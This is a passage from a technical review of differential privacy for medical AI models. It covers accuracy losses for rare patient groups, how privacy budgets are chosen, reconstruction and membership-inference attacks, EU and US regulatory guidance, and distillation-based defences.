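With the better starting point, a loss of 5 AUC points means 31 more missed diagnoses and 540 more false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 29% to 24%. With the worse starting point, the model misses 121 more diagnoses and raises about 1,500 more false alarms.

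The hospital could avoid the extra missed diagnoses by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the condition, keeping sensitivity at 81% while the AUC falls from 0.871 to 0.821 produces about 900 more false alarms. These are much easier to tolerate if an alarm leads to a radiologist's second look at an image than if it leads to a biopsy.

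Accuracy alone can hide how much worse a model performs when it is trained with differential privacy. If 5% of patients have a condition, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but finds none of them. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) tested DP-SGD on about 100,000 diagnosis records from a South Korean hospital. The AUC fell from 0.975 without privacy to 0.729 at ε of about 2.5, but the private model was still right 95% of the time, and the researchers judged its performance clinically acceptable. They also trained a second model to imitate the private one. Its accuracy was similar, but its AUC was 0.486, no better than guessing.

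### Why rare cases lose most

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples or complicated data, including darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarely photographed species. Groups that the non-private model already handled less accurately tended to lose more accuracy.

Clipping is one cause of the lost accuracy, because it shrinks the largest gradients, which usually come from unfamiliar cases. In the earlier four-patient example, clipping cut the unusual patient's share of the update from 92% to 30%.

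Noise is the other cause, and it affects small groups more. As a rough calculation, take the training run from the previous section, with 10,000 steps, a 1% chance of entering each batch, σ = 4 and ε = 1.26. A patient takes part in about 100 steps and contributes at most C to each, for a total of at most 100C. The noise in any one direction adds up to about 4C × √10,000 = 400C. One patient with a rare disease can therefore contribute at most about a quarter as much as the noise. Four such patients could at most match it, while a thousand patients with a common disease could contribute up to 250 times as much as the noise.

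Differential privacy is meant to hide the influence of any one patient. If only one patient has a disease, hiding that patient largely hides the disease too, and better software can't entirely remove this problem. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes clipping some groups less than others, but raising the threshold for a rare group either adds noise for everyone or weakens the guarantee for that group.

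Group size affects how much accuracy a group loses, but it isn't the only factor. In an extreme example from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), researchers made the digit 8 rare in a set of handwritten digits, and DP-SGD then reduced accuracy by 68 percentage points on 8s and 7 points on the other digits. But in one of two tabular datasets about people, men were the majority and still lost more accuracy than women. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, a 2026 theoretical analysis, traces unequal losses to clipping, imbalance in the data, and differences in how strongly each group's distinguishing features show up.

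### The smallest possible cost

Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation makes it possible to estimate a minimum cost. Feldman proved that, under the assumptions of his model,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off training cases that the model gets wrong)

A one-off case is the only one of its kind in the training data. τ is the expected share of future cases that are of that kind, given that it appeared exactly once.

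In Feldman's example of 50,000 samples, about 8,500 are one-offs and τ is about 0.47 / 50,000. If there are ten equally likely labels and the rest of the data gives no clue to a one-off's label, a model that doesn't memorise gets 90% of the one-offs wrong. This formula then gives a loss of 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47 / 50,000, or about 7 percentage points.

Differential privacy limits how far the model can improve on guessing. Without a given record, the model has a 10% chance of getting its label right. At ε = 1, adding the record can multiply that chance by at most 2.7, to 27%, so the model gets at least 73% of the one-offs wrong and loses at least 6 percentage points of accuracy. The minimum loss is about 2 points at ε = 2 and close to zero at ε = 8. This resembles the pattern in the review, where performance drops at strict privacy budgets but holds up at loose ones. DP-SGD can lose more than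 the minimum because its noise also disturbs what the model learns from common cases.

Feldman's calculation probably overstates the minimum for much of medicine, because a rare presentation often shares features with common ones, so a model can partly work out the answer without memorising the case. Mistakes in the labels also make memorising less useful, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* notes that memorising can reduce accuracy when mistakes are frequent. This may matter for public radiograph collections, where programs that read radiology reports produced many of the labels. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

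### Why studies of patient groups disagree

Mohammadi and colleagues found only five medical studies that examined how differential privacy affects different groups of patients. Some report wider accuracy gaps between groups. For disordered speech, for example, certain age groups lost more accuracy than others. Other studies report little effect.

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, expected differential privacy to widen the gaps between patient groups. They trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest radiographs, then compared Black with white patients in the first dataset and women with men in the second. The gaps barely changed, but the models were close to guessing for everyone, which left little room for them to be much worse for one group than for another. The AUC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.82 to 0.60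 at ε = 3.54, and the AUC for the radiographs fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84.

The AUC on radiographs was only 0.51 even at ε = 174,000, which is no protection at all, so the training method must have caused the failure. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what privacy requires. Four years later, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.874 at ε = 7.89 with a different network that they had pretrained on radiographs. Their result also undermines the conclusion of Suriyakumar and colleagues that larger datasets don't help.

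To look for a harm that the usual gap measures miss, Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated how much each group of training patients helped or hurt predictions for new patients. Without privacy, the records of patients who died helped most in predicting death, and Black patients' records helped most in predictions about Black patients. With strong privacy, the records of survivors and white patients helped most instead. The estimates are noisy, with standard deviations often several times the averages, and they come from a simple model with an AUC of 0.60. They fit the theory that small groups lose influence, but they are weak evidence of how much a well-trained model would change.

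In their 2024 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained private models that worked, and differential privacy mostly didn't widen performance gaps by age or sex. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, with 4,279 training images, yet their AUC fell the least. At ε = 0.29, it fell by 5.2 points, compared with 6.9 points for patients aged 80 and over, who had 21,137 images. The researchers think this is probably because young patients can hold still and breathe in properly, which makes their images clearer.

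Among the eight findings, the loss in accuracy was unrelated to the number of examples but tended to be larger for findings on which the ordinary model was already less accurate. Congestion lost 3.8 points at ε = 7.89, while fluid around the right lung lost 1.6. Eight findings are too few to confirm either pattern, and none of the eight is rare.

This explains much of the disagreement. By the earlier calculation, even a group with 4,279 images can influence training far more than the noise does. Feldman's argument concerns kinds of case with only one or a few examples, and dividing patients by age or sex spreads those cases across every group. A study could therefore find no gap between men and women even if the model had lost nearly all its ability to recognise a rare disease.

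When the whole dataset is small, ordinary groups can lose accuracy too. In the pancreatic cancer data, the model trained without differential privacy was 0.3 percentage points less accurate for the second-oldest quarter of patients than for everyone else. At ε = 0.29, the gap was 9.5 points. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The 2026 pretraining study shows why the gap alone is a poor measure. At ε ≤ 1, the networks trained from random weights had the smallest gap between age groups, 3.6 points, because they were close to guessing for every group. The networks pretrained on radiographs had a gap of 4.4 points, but their AUC for the worst-off group averaged 0.782, compared with 0.498 for the networks trained from random weights. Differential privacy widened the radiograph-pretrained networks' gap by only half a point. For the networks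 pretrained on photographs, the gap shrank slightly, but the AUC of the worst-off group fell by nearly 18 points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUC of the worst-off group alongside the gap.

Developers could also try to correct unequal losses in accuracy with methods designed to make models fairer. But *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) points out that little is known about how these methods combine with differential privacy, or whether they make some groups easier to attack.

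### When the exposed patients need the accuracy

Differential privacy may reduce accuracy most for the kinds of patients who most need its protection. Unusual records, such as the suspicious mammograms in Knolle and colleagues' audit, tend to be the easiest to identify, and they also contain information that the model can't learn from other records. None of these studies measured exposure and lost accuracy in the same patients, so the overlap is an inference from the theory and separate experiments.

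The guarantee protects patients already in the training data from privacy leaks, but the lower accuracy harms future patients with similar conditions, who are mostly different people.

Suriyakumar and colleagues oppose giving unusual patients a weaker privacy guarantee so that the model can learn more from them, because this would leave people who already have reason to distrust medical institutions with less privacy than everyone else. They argue that it is unethical to make these patients choose between a prediction that might leak a past abortion and a private prediction that leads to worse care.

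More records from rare groups would ease both problems, because each record would be less unusual and the group's combined effect on the model would be larger relative to the noise. For a disease with a handful of patients at each hospital, getting more records means combining data from many hospitals.

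## How small the privacy budget has to be

Medical models mostly keep their accuracy near ε = 10 and often lose a lot of it near ε = 1, so hospitals have a strong reason to choose a large budget. Researchers disagree about whether a large budget still protects patients.

The sceptics point out that, in the worst case, the definition allows an attack AUC of 0.9997 at ε = 8. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that such loose settings offer no real guarantee, and that most developers who use them describe their data as protected without testing how much privacy they achieved. Some have used budgets above 50. Another survey titled *SoK*, on synthetic tables (2026), makes the same point with the randomised survey answers described earlier, where people tell the truth 90% of the time at an ε of only 2.2. The 2020 US census used an ε of about 19.6.

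Those who accept larger budgets reply that the worst-case attacker has every training record except one and knows exactly how the algorithm works, while real attackers have much less data and knowledge. According to *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025), budgets between 100 and a billion have been enough to defeat the best reconstruction attacks on DP-SGD.

How much a large ε reveals can also depend on how many possible answers there are. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, imagines a survey that asks people to pick one of 3,790 emojis and randomises their answers. With ε = 1.1, a yes/no survey reports the true answer 75% of the time, but the emoji survey does so only 0.08% of the time because there are so many wrong answers. The emoji survey reaches 75% at ε = 9.3, which would reveal almost every answer in a yes/no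 survey.

This works only when the attacker has thousands of candidates to consider. At ε = 9.3, an attacker who had already narrowed the answer to two emojis would pick the right one about seven times in eight. Membership is also a choice between two possibilities, so the emoji argument applies much better to hiding a record's content than to hiding its presence in the data.

### Reconstruction at a budget of a billion

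The best-known medical evidence for large budgets comes from Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. They trained models on three datasets: RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images; HAM10000, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions; and MSD Liver, a small set of CT scans. The HAM10000 model had to decide whether a patient needed immediate treatment, and the MSD Liver model had to outline the liver and any tumours.

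They considered three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker has the whole dataset and only has to work out which image the model was trained on.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't know the image in advance, but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails, and has to judge which has happened.
- The "realistic" attacker has no access to the data, but runs the central server in a federated learning project and can tell the hospitals to use any network and training settings.

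Ziller and colleagues calculated theoretical limits for the first two and carried out an attack for the third. In the attack, the server puts an extra layer at the front of the network, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results and adds a number called a bias. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times some factor, and the gradient for the bias is that factor alone, so dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the pixel's value. The server also sets the batch size to one so that images don't overlap.

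In the table, the score for the first two datasets is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. For the liver scans, it is the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. An image counted as reconstructed if the reconstruction scored above 80% on a standard scale of similarity to the original.

| Dataset | ε | Score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Images reconstructed in the attack |
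|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22% | 0.8% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
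| MSD Liver | 1 | Liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | Liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| | 20 | Liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74% | 27% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | Liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | Liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the two small datasets, a privacy budget of a billion caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although five training runs per setting could have missed a small one. The same budget stopped the attack completely. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

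The contrast between 100% and 0% depends heavily on the malicious server, though. When the server controlled the network but had to use the real batch size of 3,328, it could reconstruct fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues also note that a simple check by a hospital would reveal the manipulation. The attack also uses the updates that hospitals send during training, which outsiders don't see when a hospital publishes only the finished model. So the experiment shows that a little noise defeats one powerful attack, but it is weaker evidence of how much that noise adds to the safety of a published model.

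There is also no proof that a better attack would fail. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit, which is 100% at these budgets. At a larger budget of ε = 10¹⁵, the existing attack recovered 39% of the liver images almost perfectly.

### Why the same noise doesn't hide membership

A rough calculation shows why so little noise can hide a picture. At a privacy budget of a billion, the noise in the attack on the skin images had a standard deviation of 0.02C, where C is the clipping limit on the length of a gradient. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels and its gradient is spread evenly over them. The gradient for each pixel is then about 0.003C, so the noise is about six times as large as the signal and hides the picture.

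An attacker who already has the image may only want to know whether it was in the batch. They can calculate the image's gradient and check whether the noisy update points in that direction. This combines the evidence from all 100,000 pixels, giving a signal of up to C against noise of 0.02C. With a signal up to 50 times as large as the noise, the attacker can be practically certain.

The survey of synthetic tables reports a similar split in practice. For two methods of generating synthetic data, membership inference kept getting stronger as ε rose to 1,000, while reconstruction stopped improving at a much lower ε.

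Ziller and colleagues accept that their budgets don't prevent membership inference, but they consider it of little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the patient's record. However, an attacker could plausibly have the routine blood tests that Knolle and colleagues' immunotherapy model uses, and learning that a patient was in that model's training data would reveal a cancer diagnosis. A budget of a billion would therefore be the wrong choice for that model, even if it prevents reconstruction.

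Large budgets can still weaken practical membership attacks. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which DP-SGD with budgets well above 1,000 protected against membership inference better than some defences with no proven guarantee. This is a good reason to prefer a large budget to those defences. But the evidence for protection at such budgets is experimental, so a hospital would have to check it on its own model and its most exposed patients.

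### One curve for several risks

The sceptics' figure of 0.9997 is also too pessimistic for most trained models. It is the limit for the worst algorithm that satisfies ε = 8, and DP-SGD is considerably better than that.

Every private algorithm has a trade-off curve, which gives the highest true positive rate that any membership attack can reach at each false positive rate. A single pair of ε and δ describes this curve only loosely. By using the whole curve, Kulynych and colleagues get a tighter version of the earlier limit on attribute inference and reconstruction, which also covers attempts to single out a person:

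chance of success with the model ≤ 1 − f(chance of success without it)

Here f(x) is the lowest false negative rate that any membership attack can achieve at a false positive rate of x.

Any such attack can be turned into a membership test. Suppose an attacker guesses a patient's HIV status from a model, and someone who knows the answer says "member" whenever the guess is right. The test's false positive rate is how often the guess is right when the model was trained without the patient's record, and its true positive rate is how often the guess is right when the model was trained with it. No membership test can exceed the true positive rate that the curve allows for its false positive rate, so the same limit applies to guesses of HIV status.

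The next table applies this to ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, assuming that the noise over the whole training run acts like a single bell curve, which is roughly true for long DP-SGD runs.

| Chance of success without the model | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit from the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

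Under the same assumption, the highest possible attack AUC falls from 0.9997 to about 0.88. So ε = 8 gives meaningful protection when a model is trained this way, particularly if the secret is hard to guess. It still protects membership only weakly, and it gives almost no protection to a yes/no fact that an attacker could already guess correctly half the time.

Kulynych and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a small language model, which they fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. They required that no attacker's chance of reconstructing a record rise by more than 15 percentage points, whatever it was to begin with. Using the curve, they could meet this requirement with about 20% less noise than they would have needed under an earlier method of calculating the risk. Reducing the noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

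The jump is so large partly because, at the higher noise level, the model was close to guessing. Developers can also use less noise only if they start from a target level of risk rather than a value of ε. A hospital that has already settled on ε = 8 and calculated the noise accurately can't reduce it, although it can describe the remaining risk more precisely.

The state-level figures from the 2020 census have an ε of 10.6. Under the standard conversion, an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points, but under the curve it could rise by at most 52.

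Developers could abuse these calculations by assuming an attacker who knows very little. Kulynych and colleagues contrast a marketer, who guesses a patient's HIV status from how common it is in the population, with a journalist who has looked up the patient's background. The limit for the marketer is lower, and a hospital that published only that figure would understate the risk from the journalist. For high-risk cases such as public releases, Kulynych and colleagues suggest using the largest possible rise over all starting points, which is about 60 points in the ε = 8 example.

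A hospital can also choose ε by starting from the risk it will accept. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose that the data's owner decide how confident an attacker may become and then convert that limit into a budget. Suppose an attacker who is 1% sure that a patient's records were in the training data must not become more than 10% sure. The odds may then rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9, a factor of 11, so with δ = 0 the budget is the natural logarithm of 11, or 2.4. If the hospital lets the attacker become up to 50% sure, the budget is 4.6. Either budget has to cover all of a patient's images together rather than each image separately.

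### Where reconstruction becomes possible

Experiments like Ziller and colleagues' can't show how large the budget can get before reconstruction becomes possible. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues addressed this question in September 2026. They measure privacy with ρ, a number from a variant of differential privacy that suits bell-curve noise. A ρ of about 1 corresponds to ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001.

The released model provably contains at most 1.44ρ bits of information about any one record, even for an attacker who has all the others. At a privacy budget of ρ = 1, that is enough to answer a yes/no question, such as whether the record was in the data, but far too little to reconstruct a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which consists of 12,288 numbers.

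For a record made up of d independent numbers that each follow a bell curve, their limit simplifies to

relative error of any reconstruction ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

Guessing the average every time gives a relative error of 100%. The error is at least 82% when ρ is a tenth of d, and at least 14% when ρ equals d. When ρ is three times d, the lower bound is only 0.2%, which rules out very little.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also describe an attack on linear regression that succeeds once ρ is well above d. The developer fits the model normally and then adds noise to the weights. At the best-fitting weights, the pulls of all the records and of the penalty on large weights cancel out. An attacker who has every record except one can calculate the combined pull of those records and the penalty. The missing record's pull must be equal and opposite, and its direction reveals the record's values, apart from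 their overall scale and sign. The added noise makes this calculation inexact, but the error shrinks in proportion to d/ρ.

Together, the two results imply that the transition occurs at ρ ≈ d. In tests on elephant and panda photographs at several resolutions, the attack began to work near that point each time.

The impossibility result covers any algorithm with a given ρ, including DP-SGD, but it assumes that the target record is independent of the others. A woman's mammograms resemble one another, so the result doesn't directly apply when an attacker already has some of them. The proof that the attack works covers only linear regression with noise added at the end. Nobody has shown that a neural network trained with DP-SGD becomes vulnerable at the same budget, and an attacker who lacks the other records would probably succeed only at a larger one.

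The relevant d can also be much smaller than the number of pixels. If the attacker knows an s-dimensional space that contains all the records, the transition moves to ρ ≈ s. Chest radiographs look much alike, so their effective dimension is probably well below their pixel count, though Cairney-Leeming and colleagues didn't test medical images. The emergency department records in Knolle and colleagues' audit each contain only 64 pieces of information, many of them related, so a budget that protects a radiograph could expose one of those records completely.

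A patient may also care more about keeping a single fact private than about whether an attacker can reconstruct the whole record. HIV status is a yes/no fact, so a model that leaks only one or two bits could reveal it. The large budgets that this theory permits are therefore suitable only when the danger is that an attacker could recover an entire image or note. Ziller and colleagues' budget of a billion, taken at face value, is far too large even for that, because it exceeds the number of pixels in any ordinary medical image. The theory does not guarantee that a better attack than theirs would fail.

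### What official guidance asks for

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidance is for organisations that need to judge claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. It arranges the things to check as a pyramid. When NIST released the 2023 draft, it explained that ε is at the top, how exposed the data is during collection is at the bottom, and an evaluator has to examine every level. Attack tests can't replace a proof, because a failed attack doesn't establish that an algorithm is differentially private.

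Under European data-protection law, the test is instead whether a model is anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. According to the National Law Review, the opinion calls for a case-by-case assessment, and the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be "insignificant".

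This standard doesn't require a proof. Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) lists the evidence that regulators may consider under the opinion, including differential privacy, measures against overfitting, documents on the model's theoretical resistance to re-identification, and tests against well-known attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. A hospital could therefore rely on attack tests, but a reconstruction test alone, which Ziller and colleagues' models passed, would not address everything the opinion covers.

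The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are more detailed. They are still a draft, adopted in July 2026, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public consultation ran until 30 October. One of their tests is very close to the definition of differential privacy. To check whether an inference about John Smith relies on his data, an assessor can compare what someone could infer from releases made with and without his records. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about the population. The warfarin model would mostly pass this test, since it predicted genotypes almost as well for patients outside its training data.

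The EDPB also defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to one individual, so this comparison removes all of a patient's images at once, as a patient-level guarantee does. A budget calculated for each image gives a weaker guarantee because it covers the removal of only one image.

Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. A pooled attack AUC near 0.5 would therefore be poor evidence of anonymity. But the attacker must also have reasonable confidence in the result. The EDPB doesn't count an attack as successful if, for example, the attacker infers the salaries of all of a company's employees and gets one right but can't tell which. Unlike that attack, the likelihood-ratio test gives each record a score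 that indicates how confident the attacker can be.

Under the draft, the assessor may also consider who will receive the data and what they could realistically obtain. This supports the case for large budgets when a hospital shares a model with a few trusted partners, but much less so when it publishes the weights, because anyone might then attack the model.

Other laws leave similar room for judgement. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act sets no thresholds for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, offers two ways to show that data is de-identified. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't actually know that the remaining data could still identify someone, or a qualified expert can document that the risk of identification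 is very small. An expert could presumably cite attack tests, but Tonekaboni and colleagues consider it uncertain how the identifier-removal option applies to leaks from a model.

Evidence from attack tests can go out of date. The EDPB's draft warns that re-identification tends to become easier as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. It recommends repeating the assessment periodically. If a model fails a later test, a hospital can withdraw it from a server but can't get back weights it has published.

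## What distillation alone protects

A hospital could also train the most accurate teacher it can on its patients' records, without adding noise, and release only a distilled student. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, attribute the growing interest in this approach to the student being small enough to run on users' own devices and tending to be more accurate than a model trained with differential privacy. No theorem establishes how well this approach protects the patients, so the case for its privacy rests on an informal argument and on attack tests.

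### The argument and its weak premise

The informal argument has three premises:

1. The student never sees a private record.
2. Everything the student learns about the private records passes through the teacher's answers on the transfer set.
3. The inputs in the transfer set have nothing to do with any particular patient, so the teacher's answers to them carry little information about any one record.

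If all three hold, the student can reveal little about anyone.

With a public transfer set, the first two premises are true by construction. They imply, by the same reasoning as the post-processing rule, that the student can't leak more than the teacher. But an unprotected teacher may offer some patients no protection, so for patients like the most exposed ones in Knolle and colleagues' audit, the student could still leak nearly everything.

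So the argument depends on the third premise, which is a claim about how neural networks happen to behave. Nothing in the distillation procedure limits how much one record can change the teacher's answers. Even if a record changes each answer only slightly, an attacker can combine the evidence from many answers. Suppose a patient's record shifts each answer by a tenth of that answer's standard deviation between training runs. By the formula for the AUC of one record, a single answer gives an attacker an AUC of 0.53, which is close to guessing. A thousand independent answers give an AUC of 0.99.

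Real answers aren't independent, because the randomness of a training run shifts many of them together, and most barely depend on any given record. The evidence will therefore usually build up more slowly than this. Researchers have to measure how much more slowly, though, and a reassuring result on one dataset doesn't carry over to another hospital's data.

### Three defences from 2021

*Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed using distillation alone to protect a model's training data. The method, called distillation for membership privacy, uses a teacher and student of the same size because its purpose is privacy rather than compression.

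Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main addition is to choose transfer inputs on which the teacher's answer has low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one option. If the teacher assigns a 99% probability to an image showing no pneumonia, removing one patient from its training data would probably change that answer little. A probability of 55% is more likely to depend on particular records. They support the rule with a derivation, but it assumes a particular distribution for the trained weights and uses a linear approximation to the effect of removing a record. The derivation gives a reason to prefer some inputs to others, but it doesn't limit what the chosen ones reveal. When they tried the rule on shopping records, transfer sets with lower entropy made the attacks less successful and the students less accurate.

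The method needs plenty of unlabelled data that resembles the private records, which is hard to find in medicine. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, avoid that requirement with a method called SELENA:

1. Train 25 models on overlapping random parts of the private data, arranged so that each record is missing from exactly ten of them.
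2. Label each record with the average answer of the ten models that never saw it.
3. Train the student on the private records with these new labels, then discard the 25 models.

Chourasia, Enkhtaivan and colleagues (2021) independently developed a similar idea in *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy*. They divide the records into parts and, for each part, train a teacher on all the others. Each teacher then labels the part left out of its training, and the student learns from all the labels. On a standard set of small photographs, cross-distillation worked best with 15 parts, the largest number they tried.

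SELENA and cross-distillation both drop the first premise of the informal argument, because the student trains on the private records and only the labels come from elsewhere. The student therefore depends on more than the teachers' answers, so the rule that it can't leak more than those answers do no longer applies. Both methods instead rely on the hope that a model labels a record it wasn't trained on as it would any outsider's record, so that the label reveals nothing.

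All three groups tested their methods on the Texas hospital discharge records that Shokri and colleagues had used in their earlier attack. The task is to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had. Attack accuracy in the table is the share of candidates correctly classified as members or non-members when half are members, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Defence | Model accuracy, undefended | Model accuracy, defended | Best attack, undefended | Best attack, defended |
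|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation for membership privacy | 48.7% | 48.6% | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| SELENA | 52.3% | 52.6% | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Cross-distillation | 52.5% | 52.0% | 70.0% | 56.2% |

The defences barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the attackers' advantage. When Tang and colleagues trained a model on the same records using DP-SGD at ε = 4, its accuracy was only 39.1%, and their best direct attack on it was still right 53.8% of the time.

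But an attack accuracy of 55% could mean that every patient is very slightly exposed, or that the attacker identifies one member in ten with certainty and calls everyone else a non-member. With 10,000 patients in the training data, the second case would reveal the membership of 1,000 people. None of the three evaluations used the likelihood-ratio test.

### What happens to each record

Jagielski and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio test to distillation in 2023, using four datasets: small photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and the Texas discharge records. For the photographs, they removed 5,275 duplicates, trained teachers on images drawn from a pool of 30,000, and used another 14,725 as the transfer set. For the shopping and hospital data, the teacher's pool and the transfer set each had 20,000 records.

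The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' study imitates the whole process by training 100 teachers on random selections of records and distilling each one into a student. The attacker then runs the usual test with these students as the reference models. The researchers repeated the attack on more than 1,000 models to measure, for each record, how often the test was right before and after distillation.

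Distillation lowered attack accuracy on average, but many records barely benefited. For the 5% of records it helped least, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points among the photographs, less than 5 among the shopping records and less than 4 among the hospital records.

Those three numbers alone are weaker evidence than they seem. A record that the attack could barely identify in the teacher can't become much safer in the student, so some of the least-helped 5% may never have been exposed. Each measurement also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest measured drops are partly due to chance. The comparison of individual records is stronger evidence. In each dataset, a large fraction of records were nearly as easy to identify from the student as from the teacher, and the records most exposed in the teacher tended to be the most exposed in the student. Other records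 that had been just as exposed in the teacher became much safer. A hospital couldn't tell from the average which of its patients were in which group.

### How answers about other images give a record away

The student in these experiments never saw the private records, so the information must have reached it through the teacher's answers on other inputs. To test this, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker sees only the teacher's answers on the transfer set and never queries any model with the private record.

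For each pair of a private record and a transfer input, the attack compared the answers of teachers trained with the record and teachers trained without it, then multiplied the likelihood ratios from the different inputs. The simplest version did no better than chance, but the attack began to work after two changes. The first was to look at the probability the teacher gives to the private record's label, whatever the transfer input shows. For example, training on a picture of a red parrot labelled "bird" mostly changes the probability of "bird" that the teacher gives to other pictures. The second was to keep only the handful of inputs for which the record changes the teacher's answers most, because the rest added noise.

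The parrot example comes from the study, where the attack used the teacher's outputs on ten other images to determine with 73% accuracy whether the parrot image had been in the training data. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others showed other things in similar reds, which the teacher scored as slightly more bird-like if it had trained on the parrot.

This contradicts the third premise, since nobody choosing a transfer set would have thought those images were related to the parrot. In a medical version, one unusual pneumonia case could make the teacher slightly more likely to predict pneumonia for any radiograph from the old scanner used in that case.

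For most photographs, the leak through this channel was small. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack found about 0.1% of members, ten times as many as guessing would find. The leak varied a great deal between datasets and was largest for the hospital records. The records that were most exposed in the teacher stayed exposed to an attacker who saw only the teacher's answers about other patients.

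Attacking the student worked better than attacking the answers it was trained on, even though the student can't contain more information about the private records than those answers do. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training makes the information easier to find, because the student interpolates between the answers. The attacker can then query the student directly about the private record instead of inferring it from the answers for other images. A weak result from attacking the answers therefore can't establish that they are safe to publish.

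### Duplicates, temperature and the transfer set

When Jagielski and colleagues put the near-duplicate photographs back into the transfer set, private images with a near-copy there became significantly easier to identify. The researchers recommend removing such copies before distilling.

Hospitals would find it hard to keep the transfer set separate from the teacher's training data. Few public medical images resemble the private ones, so the obvious transfer set is the hospital's own unlabelled archive, and many patients will have scans in both sets. A woman with 18 mammograms could have nine in the training data and nine in the transfer set. Software that looks for duplicate images might not match mammograms taken two years apart, so the hospital would do better to divide the data by patient.

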